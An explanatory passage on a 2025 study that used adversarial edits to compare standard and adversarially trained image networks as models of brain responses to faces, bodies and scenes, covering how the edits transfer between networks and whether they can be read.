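Neuroscientists use image networks to predict brain activity. They scan people viewing photographs, then fit a linear model that predicts the activity of each small volume of brain tissue from a network's features. Many networks predict about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, brain models*, used adversarial edits to look for differences between networks that prediction accuracy doesn't show.

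One study tested 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 as models of brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Adversarial edits with an L2 budget of 5, which people could not detect in a pilot study, greatly changed the ordinary networks' predictions, while noise of the same size had little effect. The adversarially trained networks were much more stable, although they predicted brain activity about as accurately as the ordinary ones.

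An edit made for one ordinary network hardly affected the others, and the ordinary networks' most sensitive directions were almost perpendicular to one another. The sensitive directions of the adversarially trained networks overlapped more. This might be partly because those networks were all ResNet-50s, whereas the ordinary networks had many different architectures.

McNeal and Ratan Murty then fixed the size of the effect and raised the perturbation budget until each network reached it. The adversarially trained networks needed much larger edits, which made recognisable changes to the pictures. Edits for the face region made pictures look either more like faces or less like them, and edits meant to weaken the response to scenes blurred or erased parts of the background. The ordinary networks reached the same effect with edits that showed nothing recognisable.

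Edits from the robust networks also transferred better than edits from the ordinary networks, and noise of equal size did not have the same effect. Larger edits may transfer better whatever their source, so a stricter control would enlarge the ordinary networks' edits to the same size. It is not yet clear whether the brain shares these directions, and McNeal and Ratan Murty present the edited pictures as predictions for later experiments with people.

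The same PGD search can therefore produce a readable edit on one model and what looks like noise on another, even when both models predict equally well. An edit can be unreadable even if the model uses features that people can see. In the example with two directions, the ordinary classifier uses the visible direction, but an L2 step along its gradient moves the input 100 times as far in the faint direction as in the visible one.
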